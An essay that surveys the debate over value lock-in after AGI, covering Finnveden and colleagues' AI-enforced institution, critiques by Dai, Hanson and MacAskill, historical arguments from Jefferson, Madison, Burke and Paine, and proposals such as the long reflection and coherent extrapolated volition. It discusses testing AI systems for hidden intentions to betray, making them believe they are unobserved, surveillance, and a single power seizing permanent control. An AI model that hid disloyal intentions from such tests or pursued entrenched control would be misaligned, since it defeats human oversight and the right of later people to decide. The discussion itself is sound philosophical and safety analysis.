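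Finnveden and colleagues suggest two ways of dealing with this. The institution could supervise a system closely whenever it faced a clearly unprecedented situation. It could also develop tools for reading the system's internal computations and use them to look for an intention to betray. These tools might also let testers convince the system that nobody was testing it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could more likely than not build highly transparent AGI eventually, if it chose its systems partly for their transparency and put substantial resources into analysing them. They have considerable doubt about this, and the later stages of the design depend heavily on this one.

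### Defending the institution

If loyal AI systems ran the economy and the army, people couldn't bring the institution down just by refusing to cooperate. They would have to take active steps against it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would have to stop anyone from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and from escaping into unclaimed parts of space, where they might build a rival civilisation. It might also have to suppress certain ideas or inventions, though they think this fairly unlikely. Suppression would be necessary if some argument could corrupt AI systems exposed to it, or if the institution relied on outdated AI for its stability and somebody else could build better systems.

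To put an upper limit on the cost of surveillance, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one loyal AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight specialised chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. The world had enough chips for only a few million systems of that size, but they expect AGI to make computing much cheaper and society much richer. They also think far less surveillance would probably be enough. An institution that could prevent revolutions could still let people change things by voting.

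Natural disasters threaten machines less than they threaten humans. Finnveden and colleagues use Ord's estimate of about one in 10,000 for the existential risk from natural causes this century. If that risk never changed, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years and kills crops. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait until the dust cleared, and no biological pandemic could infect them.

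Of the other dangers, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cyberattacks, because a hack that caused limited damage in a divided world might be disastrous where one institution ran everything. The sun will end complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, so to last longer, an institution would have to leave. It might eventually meet an alien civilisation with a stronger army, though probably not for billions of years, according to the models they cite. After that, the limits are the exhaustion of usable energy and possible surprises in physics.

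They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so without changing at all. They are less sure about trillions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last that long, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. These estimates are about whether people could build the institution, not whether they will. They think keeping the AI systems loyal is the weakest part. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

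### Learning, and mistakes that every copy shares

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that happen when the programs run as they should. For example, an AI system that enforces a slavery ban has to learn about new kinds of work, and this learning might change its goals.

Jim Buhler, another participant in the Forethought discussion, pointed out that if a system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, lock-in would be the default and the elaborate institution would be unnecessary. Finnveden agreed that most of the institution's judges and supervisors would become irrelevant, since the founders could store the file with enough backups. He and his co-authors designed the institution for the case where goals can't be separated this way. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture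 of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all closely connected to what they know. If AGI turns out to be similar, nobody can be sure that learning a new fact won't change its values.

The slavery ban depends on concepts such as "person", "work" and "consent", and emulation makes all of them harder to apply. If one person can become a thousand within hours, it is unclear who gave consent and whom it binds. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper on artificial agents calls this kind of breakdown an ontological crisis, in which a system's picture of the world changes so much that its old goal no longer clearly refers to anything. Finnveden and colleagues consider this an especially hard form of drift. A fresh judge avoids three centuries of gradual reinterpretation, but still has to work out how the old concepts apply to a changed world, and has only a single briefing to do it.

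Voting among many judges helps less here than their number might suggest, because copies of the same mind tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies of a drafter share the same upbringing, blind spots and weaknesses for certain kinds of argument, and giving them different briefings makes their errors only somewhat more independent. The cryptographer Wei Dai made a related criticism in the discussion of the Forethought paper. He imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to create twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is persuasive only because of a flaw in reasoning that every AI system in the civilisation shares, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation therefore stops achieving its original goal even though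 everyone remains loyal to it.

Dai couldn't see how anyone would build a filter that caught every argument of this kind, because the people or machines building it might have the same flaw. Finnveden broadly agreed, for civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values. His best guess was that a competent civilisation with plenty of time, open minds and many independent reviews would usually reach correct beliefs where correctness is well defined. He was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their present views, an attachment that many people interested in lock-in share.

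### Whether the group in control would stay the same

Another forum participant doubted that any group would be "immortal" in the sense of keeping roughly the same character and share of power over very long periods. They argued that civilisation has never had much central control over its cultural values, and that aligning AI would not obviously provide it. Cultural and evolutionary pressures could still move values far from where they started. The participant thought some forms of lock-in were likely but doubted the more radical ones, and feared that attempts at lock-in would restrict innovation and let the whole system decay.

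Hanson uses the word "rot" for what happens to systems that have adapted too closely to their surroundings. On his podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he explained it with beetles. A beetle in a varied, changing environment has to be a generalist. If some of its descendants settle in a stable desert, they become better suited to the desert and worse at living anywhere else, so they give rise to fewer new species. Similarly, a government that had spent a million years handling only situations it had tested beforehand might be very good at handling them but helpless when it met an alien fleet.

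Past failures to control culture are limited evidence against the design, because no past ruler could store a mind or build a loyal workforce. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether all humans would lose power if AI were aligned, because a few dozen people might control the leading countries and AI companies. It is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely, or tolerate so much cultural drift, that they lost their own influence. This is a fair reply to the idea that cultural change would remove them from power, but a weaker reply to the possibility that their own values would change and they would be perfectly happy about it. The stored judges are meant to prevent this, but they can do so only if the people in charge keep obeying them or have already handed enforcement to machines that will obey them.

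### What the institution does to its own minds

A stored judge wakes up, learns that centuries have passed, decides a case and is then shut down. Another copy, which knows nothing of the first, wakes for the next case. If the judge is an emulated human, each copy loses everything it learned and thought after waking, and some people would regard this as death rather than forgetting. Testing a digital person's loyalties could be worse for that person. Finnveden and colleagues describe how testers might run thousands of conversations with separate copies, some under severe stress, some drugged, and some after years in an artificial environment.

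Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems for human minds. AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake, in which case the institution could be a moral catastrophe. They leave the question mostly open, but note that very different minds might suffer from very different things, so designers may be able to create systems that these procedures wouldn't harm.

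The drafter could consent in advance to any number of copies, resets and tests, but the copies would undergo them, and a copy that changed its mind at its ten-thousandth waking would have no way to leave. Designing a judge that doesn't mind this treatment raises a different worry, because a slaveholder who could breed contented slaves would still be a slaveholder. The problem is especially awkward for the government in the example, because it has asked a fresh judge whether starting up a thousand accountants every morning and deleting them every evening amounts to slavery, and a ruling that it does would appear to cover the judge as well.

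The institution would have to either accept that answer as a correct application of the ban and dismantle the system that enforces it, or treat the answer as a sign that something had corrupted the judge. Founders who expect to use emulations would be wise to decide between these responses before storing anyone.

### Stagnation as the price of stability

Every check in the design becomes easier when less changes. Judges have fewer new concepts to learn, and testers have fewer unfamiliar situations to simulate. If the institution never builds a better AI, testers can also be sure that they match the systems they test. So a very cautious institution would be under constant pressure to prevent change.

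Finnveden and colleagues describe increasingly strict measures an institution could take to keep its values fixed. It might begin by keeping its AI systems away from particular arguments that had caused trouble. It could then forbid all reasoning that might plausibly change anyone's values, which would end progress in philosophy. Even values that couldn't withstand examination could survive indefinitely if nobody examined them. At the extreme, the institution would halt technological and social change altogether, so that no case ever arose that the founders hadn't considered. But if it stopped developing technology before it could leave Earth, it would not outlast the planet.

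In the forum discussion, Finnveden sketched how a ban on philosophy might work. Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would do anything that resembled ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that technology could be kept separate from philosophy, since new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. The emulated accountant is an example, because a society can't license brain emulation without deciding whether a copy is a person. A complete ban on philosophy would therefore rule out emulation too.

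Finnveden and colleagues think that all institutions that reflect seriously might end up behaving in very similar ways, perhaps because there are moral truths for them to discover. If so, an institution could keep an arbitrary set of values only by refusing to think about them. AGI could then stabilise a wide variety of values only in institutions that avoided some kinds of philosophy, and Finnveden and colleagues hope such avoidance would be uncommon.

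Dai's broader complaint was that feasibility is the wrong question. If the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the value that the universe could have contained, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility. How much value a plan destroys depends on what it fixes. An institution enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction has to catch flagrant violations, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could do so without matching its creators' judgement in every borderline case. It could therefore tolerate a good deal of new thinking about everything else. A complete moral code reaches into every part of life, so almost any new idea might threaten it. The slavery ban is somewhere between the two, because its central cases are easy to judge but technology creates more hard cases as it changes what can count as a person.

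### Other routes to lasting control

Lasting control might not require such an elaborate institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspected in the Forethought paper that values could stabilise by default if people stopped dying, technology stopped advancing, and anyone could easily align AI systems with any goal that wasn't a competitive disadvantage. MacAskill developed this idea in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

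Some of these routes give rulers more control over who comes after them. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers could instead design their subjects' preferences. A population that sincerely loved its leader would need no surveillance, so a permanent dictatorship might have none of the apparatus people associate with totalitarianism. Individuals could also fix their own values. A zealot might alter his brain so that no evidence could shake his faith, and others might make themselves permanently horrified by whatever views their neighbours condemned. Preferences that include a wish to keep those same preferences would be particularly hard to undo.

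Other routes to lock-in remove the shocks that used to overturn rulers. Once people have invented everything important, no new weapon or communications medium will upset the balance of power. Advanced AI would also help rulers foresee trouble and avoid blunders. A single dominant power, such as Bostrom's singleton, would face no outside competition.

Control could also build up in stages, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such stages would last more than a million years. If each had an independent 95% chance of success, the government would have about a 42% chance of completing them all. At 99%, the chance would be about 84%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the argument depends heavily on each stage being twice as long as the last without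 being riskier, since a constant yearly risk would eventually bring the government down.

This makes the start of lock-in hard to spot. It can begin without anyone announcing a million-year plan, and the early steps might look like ordinary emergency measures. MacAskill thinks the process could already have begun. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built its liberal principles into institutions enforced by AGI, its founders would have shaped the distant future through an eighteenth-century document.

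A reader of Forethought's summary of the argument asked what would happen if several undying institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one wiped out the others, and natural selection would then determine which values survived. MacAskill's longer essay contains two possible answers. Rivals could agree to a compromise enforced by AI systems, as Finnveden and colleagues also suggested, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody. He thinks the second is plausible once people have settled other star systems, in which case whoever claimed a star first, or bought it at auction, could keep it indefinitely. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them, so the first owners could keep their stars for ever only if defence kept its advantage against all future weapons.

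## The case for leaving values open to change

Anyone who built an institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe would have to judge their own values good enough to keep. People in most earlier ages would have judged theirs the same way. In the fourth chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks what would have happened if one of those ages had fixed its values permanently. Most of them accepted slavery, so an institution built then might now be protecting slavery as reliably as it could protect a ban on it. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), another Crooked Timber post on the book, quotes MacAskill as preferring to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. If lock-in is going to happen anyway, he would rather it fixed open-minded, "morally exploratory" values than narrow ones.

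One reason to leave values open to change is that they may be wrong. Another is that later people may be entitled to choose their own values, however good their ancestors' values were. Either argument could succeed without the other. For example, someone who is certain that slavery is wrong can entrench a ban on it without worrying much about error, but they still have to explain what right they have to bind people born a thousand years from now.

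### How likely a serious moral mistake is

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that his own society is probably committing a wrong on the scale of slavery or the Holocaust without knowing it. The harm must be closer to death or enslavement than to insult, it must affect huge numbers, and responsibility for it must extend well beyond the people who inflict it. On his account, an American who never owned a slave but bought what slaves produced shared the blame.

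Williams begins by observing that almost every past society oppressed people on irrelevant grounds, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and that many of those responsible seem to have been proud of it. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they, unlike the barbarians, had abolished human sacrifice. This was real progress, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are right, his is the first generation to find them obvious. He thinks it naive to assume that moral error ended just then, because the first generation to get everything right will probably have had parents who got nearly everything right.

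Williams admits that he isn't a historian and that his belief that past wrongdoers were sincere is largely an impression. Their sincerity matters to the argument because a slaveholder who knew slavery was wrong and kept slaves for the money had no moral blind spot. If most wrongdoers were like that, history would mainly be a warning about greed and power, and giving later generations more time to think would do less good.

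His other argument is based on probability rather than history. Suppose someone considers fifteen independent questions, such as whether her country's prisons or abortion laws are a moral catastrophe, and is 95% confident each time that the answer is no. The chance that she is right about all fifteen is 0.95 to the power 15, or about 46%, so she should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one catastrophe is under way.

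Such a list is easy to fill because we could be wrong in opposite directions. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what counts, and a pig has even a hundredth as much as a human, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is also a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, a mistaken morality has led about a million women a year to upend their lives for unplanned pregnancies.

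There may also be mistakes that nobody has considered. Williams suggests, for example, that the two halves of a human brain might contain separate minds, one of which only takes orders from the other. America would then have 300 million unnoticed slaves. He doesn't claim that this is likely, but it is an awkward case for anyone who wants to fix a ban on slavery, because the preserved mind of someone who drafted the ban might well rule that it was never meant to cover half a brain.

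The 46% depends heavily on the inputs. With 99% confidence on each question, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14%, which is still a large risk for a decision that nobody can reverse. With 95% confidence on each, if the judgements share an assumption that makes them all right or all wrong together, the chance stays at 5% however long the list grows. Williams considers his figures conservative, since a full list would be much longer and some items on it deserve more than a 5% chance.

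Williams recommends that a society prepare for mistakes in general, because hedging against each one separately won't work. A country that may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, for example, has no safe option. A society should try to learn faster, in ethics as well as science, and get what it learns to the people who make decisions. It should also save money and keep its laws flexible, so that it can change course quickly once it finds a mistake. Williams thinks even the pro-slavery supporters of the Corwin amendment should have seen that they might be wrong. He is almost as critical of Prohibition, because Congress put the ban on alcohol itself into the constitution, so Americans who had lived under the ban needed a supermajority to overrule people who hadn't. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have experienced it choose to renew it.

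The same reasoning seems to count against the Thirteenth Amendment, which put the abolition of slavery beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. An abolitionist could reply that the risk of error depends heavily on how many judgements a society fixes. If a moral code contains two hundred independent rules and each is 99% certain, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 87%. For a single rule the chance is 1%, and most people are far more than 99% sure that slavery is wrong. The argument from error is therefore a strong objection to fixing a whole moral code but a weak one to fixing a short list of prohibitions.

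A flexible society can also act quickly on a bad idea. Williams would consider sacrificing some privacy, and some medical care for the old and dying, to speed up intellectual progress. He concedes that later generations might have to reverse those measures.

### Whether the dead may bind the living

Thomas Jefferson set out a classic version of the argument from later people's claims in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789). He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use and profit from it without owning it outright. A man's land stops being his when he dies, so he has no natural right to leave it burdened with his debts. With such a right, he could use up the income of several generations in his own lifetime. A whole generation has no more rights than its members put together, so it can't pass on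 its debts either. The historian Herbert Sloan points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) that much of this was commonplace by then, but Jefferson went on to calculate a time limit.

Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members were all born on the same day, came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then worked out how long it would take for most of the adults alive at the time of a decision to die. He used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. If that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table, there would always be 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no debt could validly run for longer than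 that, and that every law and constitution expired after the same period. Enforcing one beyond that would be "an act of force and not of right".

In a population of constant size, newcomers make up half the adults when half the original adults have died. If people stopped dying, the two events would no longer coincide. A council of emulated founders could defend itself with Jefferson's principle, since its members would still be alive and the majority that made the law might never die off. But if children kept arriving, newcomers would outnumber the original adults once the adult population had doubled. Since the founders might never die, a time limit on laws in such a society would have to be based on the newcomers' claim to a say.

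Jefferson argued that being able to repeal a law does not make people free of it, because a majority cannot always get its way fairly. He wrote that representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them, so a law that expires is easier to control than one that people must repeal.

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), answered that the same obstacles would make it hard to renew a good law. If the slavery ban lapsed every 19 years, slaveholders could bring slavery back by blocking one renewal vote, without having to persuade a majority.

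Madison also worried that a constitution needing regular renewal would lose the respect people give to old institutions, create factions, and leave the country without a government if renewal failed. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because nobody could be sure that the laws protecting it would survive. He disputed the principle itself too. He argued that the living have a natural right only to the earth in its natural state, and that they owe something in return for the improvements the dead made to it. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born, and he thought the existing debt of the United States might mainly benefit later generations. He proposed that the burdens one generation passes on must not exceed the benefits that come with them.

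Madison relied on tacit assent instead of expiry dates for laws. He held that people accept an established law unless they actively show that they reject it. He thought society couldn't do without some such idea, since even majority rule binds people born into it who never agreed to it.

Madison's criterion of tacit assent is a good reason to keep old laws, but it is a poor defence of lock-in. Silence is evidence of consent only if people could have objected effectively, and a population facing an army of loyal machines could not. Rulers who designed their subjects' preferences, as MacAskill imagines, could ensure that nobody ever wanted to object. The most complete form of control would then qualify as unanimous consent under Madison's criterion.

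His test of burdens and benefits is more useful. A ban on slavery would probably pass, because it burdens later people little and protects all of them. A complete moral code would be less likely to pass, because later people may not want what the founders regard as a gift.

### Burke and Paine

The same dispute became public in an argument about the French Revolution. Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), denied that the English had a right to choose their kings. Even if they had once had it, he wrote, they had given it up in 1688 "for themselves and for all their posterity forever". Thomas Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791), replied that the Parliament of 1688 could act for the people it represented, but that no parliament or generation could have the right to decide permanently how the world should be governed. Burke would not answer him directly, but quoted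 several pages of Paine's book in *An Appeal from the New to the Old Whigs* (1791) without naming him.

Paine compared binding posterity with slavery. "Man has no property in man", he wrote, and no generation has property in those that follow. This comparison is much stronger against founders who want to decide how later people should worship, marry or spend their time than against a society trying to end slavery for ever. Taken literally, it suggests that such a society would be claiming to own everyone born afterwards, but a ban on owning people takes away nothing that Paine thought later generations were entitled to.

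Paine was less radical than Jefferson. He accepted that old laws could remain in force, since people who could repeal a law and chose not to were in effect consenting to it. He objected to laws declared unrepealable, because people can't consent to a law they aren't allowed to repeal. By his standard, an ordinary slavery ban could last as long as people kept it, but a clause forbidding its repeal would be void.

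Burke also wanted society to be able to change. He warned that a state "without the means of some change" lacks the means to preserve itself, and he thought the English had understood this on the two occasions when they were without a king. He described liberties as an inheritance that people could add to but would not lose. He saw society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. This gives the living a reason not to discard what they inherit. It also counts against founders who want to settle everything at once, since they would be making every decision for their future partners.

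Burke was much more confident about morality itself, where he thought there were no discoveries left to make. If he was right, the argument from error fails, and a society can only lose by changing its values. But he published this in 1790, seventeen years before Britain abolished its slave trade. A society that fixed its morality in 1790 would also have fixed its exclusion of enslaved people. This is true even if, as a defender of Burke could say, the abolitionists merely applied an old principle to people whom others had excluded, because plenty of educated people had failed to apply it.

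### Whether moral progress is real

Both MacAskill and Williams assume that a society improves when it gives up slavery. A sceptic could say that "progress" only means change towards our own values. On this view, earlier ages look worse to us because we judge them by present standards, and a Roman magistrate might think just as badly of us by his.

Values would seem to have progressed even if they had wandered at random. In the simplest kind of random walk, the typical distance between the values held at two dates grows with the square root of the time between them. The values of people 400 years ago would therefore seem about twice as far from ours as those of people 100 years ago. Historians in any century would see earlier values gradually approaching their own, so this pattern is poor evidence that values have been getting better.

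Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can still defend part of the induction. Williams addresses his paper mainly to them. If slavery is wrong whatever people think of it, the Romans who accepted it were mistaken and did not merely have different tastes. If values change at random, without regard to the truth, present values are probably wrong too. But to expect later generations to find the truth, a realist has to show that moral change tends to go in the right direction. MacAskill thinks views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through people persuading one another by those means. Much moral change in history came from conquest or population growth instead, and he agrees that such success doesn't show that a society is morally better.

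Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts. A commenter on *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a blog post about Williams's paper of the same title, thinks people in a hundred years may see catastrophes in the society of 2025, but adds that "there's no one true reference frame". On this view, their judgement would not show that we had been wrong. An anti-realist might therefore see little reason to give up control to people who will simply care about different things.

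An anti-realist can still recognise some mistakes in her values. Many defenders of slavery, for example, held false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Her values may also conflict with one another, or include attitudes she would drop if she understood their effects. These are errors by her own standards, and if she cares more about what she would think after reflection than about what she thinks today, she has a reason to leave room for correction. Realists and anti-realists would then both have grounds to welcome changes that come from evidence and argument, and to distrust changes that come from propaganda. They would still disagree about a change that no amount of reflection would lead us to accept, because a realist has to admit that it might be right, while an anti-realist can simply call it a loss.

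### How good values could be lost

MacAskill suggests that the abolition of slavery may not have been inevitable. If so, present values partly reflect luck, which strengthens his warning about lock-in. But this also weakens the case for leaving values open to change, because a gain that depended on luck could be lost the same way.

Robin Hanson responded to the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argues that MacAskill conflates two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition in a stable universe could gradually select the fittest values without anyone being in charge. He doubts that immortality makes the first much more likely. Firms, clubs and cities can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software degrades over time although it is immortal too. The only route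 to permanent control that he thinks MacAskill describes convincingly is a single AI system quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. The later design by Finnveden and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it depends on error correction and constant checking of the AI staff and doesn't require a sudden leap in ability.

Hanson's criticism of MacAskill's remedies is harder to answer. MacAskill does not want to leave the outcome to competition, because the ideologies with the strongest armies could then suppress the rest. He suggests international norms to stop any country becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a firm from dominating a market. He accepts that people must then lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. But Hanson argues that a body strong enough to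 limit competition between nations, or to delay change while people deliberate, could also freeze values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under competition alone. He also doubts that expert deliberation has much influenced moral change so far.

He gives no evidence about the relative speeds, and Bostrom's argument about ruthless competitors shows why unregulated competition is frightening too. But his point still means that a society can't keep its values open to change just by declining to lock anything in. Someone has to protect that openness, and whoever protects it may be in the best position to end it.

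### When locking is the better bet

In a simple model, the disagreement over locking in values depends on whether they are more likely to improve or decay. Suppose present values are worth 50. If people leave them open, they improve to 100 with probability *a*, decay to 0 with probability *b*, and otherwise stay as they are. The expected value of openness is then 100*a* + 50(1 − *a* − *b*), or 50 + 50*a* − 50*b*. Locking gives 50 for certain, so it is better only if *b* exceeds *a*. Openness is worth 55 with a 30% chance of improvement and a 20% chance of decay, and 45 if those chances are reversed.

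The threshold moves when the possible gain and loss differ in size. If improvement would add *G* and decay would subtract *L*, locking values in is better when *bL* is greater than *aG*.

| Value after improvement | Value after decay | Locking is better when |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | *b* is more than *a* |
| 60 | 0 | *b* is more than a fifth of *a* |
| 1,050 | 0 | *b* is more than 20 times *a* |
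| 100 | −150 | *b* is more than a quarter of *a* |

Someone who thinks present values are already close to the best possible should therefore lock them even if decay is fairly unlikely. But if they expect moral discoveries to make the future vastly better, they should keep values open even if decay is much more likely than improvement. The last row represents a fear that decay would produce something worse than an empty universe, such as a galaxy full of slaves. That would be a reason to lock at least the values that prevent this.

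The first row also assumes that present values are worth 50. On Williams's figures, there is a 54% chance that they contain a catastrophe. If that would make them worth 0, locking them in is worth only 23 on average. If openness still leads to 100 with probability *a* whether or not present values contain a catastrophe, and values already at 0 can't fall further, locking them in is better only when *b* is more than about 3.3 times *a*.

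So far the model compares locking now with staying open for ever, but a society can also wait and lock later. Suppose its values have a 30% chance of improving and a 40% chance of decaying. Locking now is then worth 50 and permanent openness 45. If people could recognise every decay as it began and lock their values before any damage was done, waiting would be worth 65. Waiting is still better than locking now as long as they catch more than a quarter of the decays in time.

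Waiting is less attractive if a rival might impose its own values in the meantime. If that outcome is worth 0, even a society that catches every decay should wait only if the chance of a rival doing this is below about 23%. Decay may also be hard to recognise from the inside, because people who are coming to accept serfdom will judge the change by values that have already begun to shift. A preserved mind that could comment but not rule might help them notice.

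Burke's inheritance would be better than any of these policies, since it would allow improvement while preventing decay. But somebody would have to judge each time whether a change was an improvement, and that judgement can be wrong. Congress presumably thought Prohibition was an improvement when it voted to add it to the constitution.

The scores have to come from someone's values. A supporter of Corwin's amendment in 1861 could have used the same model, given a slaveholding America 50 and an America without slavery 0, and concluded that he should lock, with no sign of a problem in the arithmetic. If he had scored every future by how closely its values matched his own, his present values would have received the highest possible score, and *a* would have been zero by definition. He could have given improvement a chance only if he believed in a standard that his own opinions could fail to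 meet, whether that was a moral truth or what he would have thought after learning more.

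## The case for fixing the procedure but not the values

Someone who distrusts their own values but fears decay can fix how values change and leave open what they change to. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues expect this to appeal to groups that are very unsure what the distant future should look like. Such a group would defer to later people, but it might still want to give them good conditions for thinking and ensure that only the conclusions they reach could change those conditions.

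A society that took this position might permanently guarantee that every adult can vote, that anyone can argue for or against any law, and that nobody can change the law by bribing, invading or reprogramming the voters. It would not make its ban on slavery permanent. The ban would last for as long as people remained convinced it was right.

### The long reflection and viatopia

The best-known proposal is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life is and what kind of society would be best. In principle everyone could take part. That safety and a rule against irreversible acts would be fixed, while almost everything else would stay open, including whether to settle other planets.

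Deciding which acts are irreversible is harder than it looks. People could spend two centuries arguing about whether the emulated accountant's thousand copies are slaves, while the firm deletes the copies every evening. Deleting them is irreversible if they are people and trivial if they are not. So deciding which acts must wait already requires answers to some of the questions that people are supposed to settle through reflection.

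MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the term for an intermediate stage at which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody knows yet what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where to go but can still see why they should climb to higher ground. MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which every generation has done in ways that its descendants found obviously wrong. He also thinks it isn't enough to solve urgent problems one at a time, because that approach gives no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

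MacAskill describes higher ground using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever their other aims. A society might have primary goods too, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, arrange debate so that better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

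Most of the primary goods are uncontroversial, but they would help a slaveholding empire as much as any other society. The steering conditions are supposed to guide a society towards better values, but they are much harder to check. For example, it is hard to tell whether the better arguments are winning a debate, because the losing side usually thinks its own were better.

### Deliberating while AI systems compete

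A long reflection seems to require people to stop competing while they think. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this a lot to ask, because two rivals, Alice and Bob, would have to give up both fighting and any economic development that could later put one of them ahead. He suggests that they instead each hand over their business and defence to aligned AI systems, which keep competing while Alice and Bob take their time deciding what they want. They then tell their systems how to use whatever the systems have gained.

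People have always been able to fight first and think later, but decades of fighting change them. AI systems could do so much of the work that Alice's own contribution would no longer matter, so she would have no reason to let the contest change her. Leaving the work to AI would also protect the tastes of the music lover who postpones her concerts, as long as nothing else changed them.

Christiano's plan fixes people's safety and their control over their resources, and leaves each person free to reach any conclusion. But people would start with very different amounts of resources. A slaveholder who entered the arrangement with a plantation would have far more influence over the future than the people enslaved there. Christiano accepts that any real version would benefit some people at the expense of others.

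The other difficulty is persuasion. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments to think well, but Bob's AI might be able to convince her of almost anything. Christiano knows of no clean way to allow honest argument while keeping out manipulation, and he expects this part to be messy.

### Developers who leave no mark

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, thinks the small group that builds the first AGI may have to take some drastic step to stop anyone else from destroying the world with the technology. Critics ask whether so few people should have so much control over the future. Soares agrees that they shouldn't decide what it looks like. He thinks they should end the immediate danger and then hand that decision to some healthy process that allows moral growth, without steering the result themselves. If they did this properly, it wouldn't matter which group had done it.

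He dismisses a binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future as unworkable, but he says little about what the healthy process would be. He thinks people could work that out once nobody was in danger of being killed by AGI the next day. His confidence that a group would hand over control rests partly on the attitudes of alignment researchers, who in his experience take moral humility for granted. Those attitudes are weak evidence of how the researchers would behave once they had power, and no evidence of how a government would behave if it took the project away from them.

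One person who replied to Soares raised the harder problem that preserving the future's freedom also preserves the possibility of torture. This commenter most dreaded being offered a button that would end all suffering but lock in the commenter's own opinions about what makes life good. Developers who took Soares literally would have to refuse even a button that only abolished slavery, because pressing it would leave a mark on the future, though one that most people would be glad of.

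### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already set out a much more specific handover. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

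A superintelligent AI would do something similar for humanity. It would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted this to catch moral mistakes early. If later generations would be horrified by something that seems normal now, as people came to be by slavery, the AI should find that out and act on it today.

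Such predictions can fail because a person's future wishes may be unpredictable, contradictory, or so far from her present outlook that nobody could explain them to her. Yudkowsky would give less weight to wishes with any of these faults, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He would also require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, since a warning from a wiser self deserves attention even when its reasons are hard to follow. If the exercise proved too chaotic, the system should shut itself down safely.

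Yudkowsky first presented these rules about agreement as part of the starting process, but he changed his mind before he finished the essay. He came to see the process as an "initial dynamic", whose main purpose is to find out what people would like to replace it with. They might choose a legislature, a constitution, a better way of extrapolating wishes, or no AI at all. He repeated the point on a mailing list that June. The rules about agreement conflicted with this purpose because they might have made the process too hard to replace. If people had to compromise over every change to the rules, the requirement to compromise would itself be very hard to remove.

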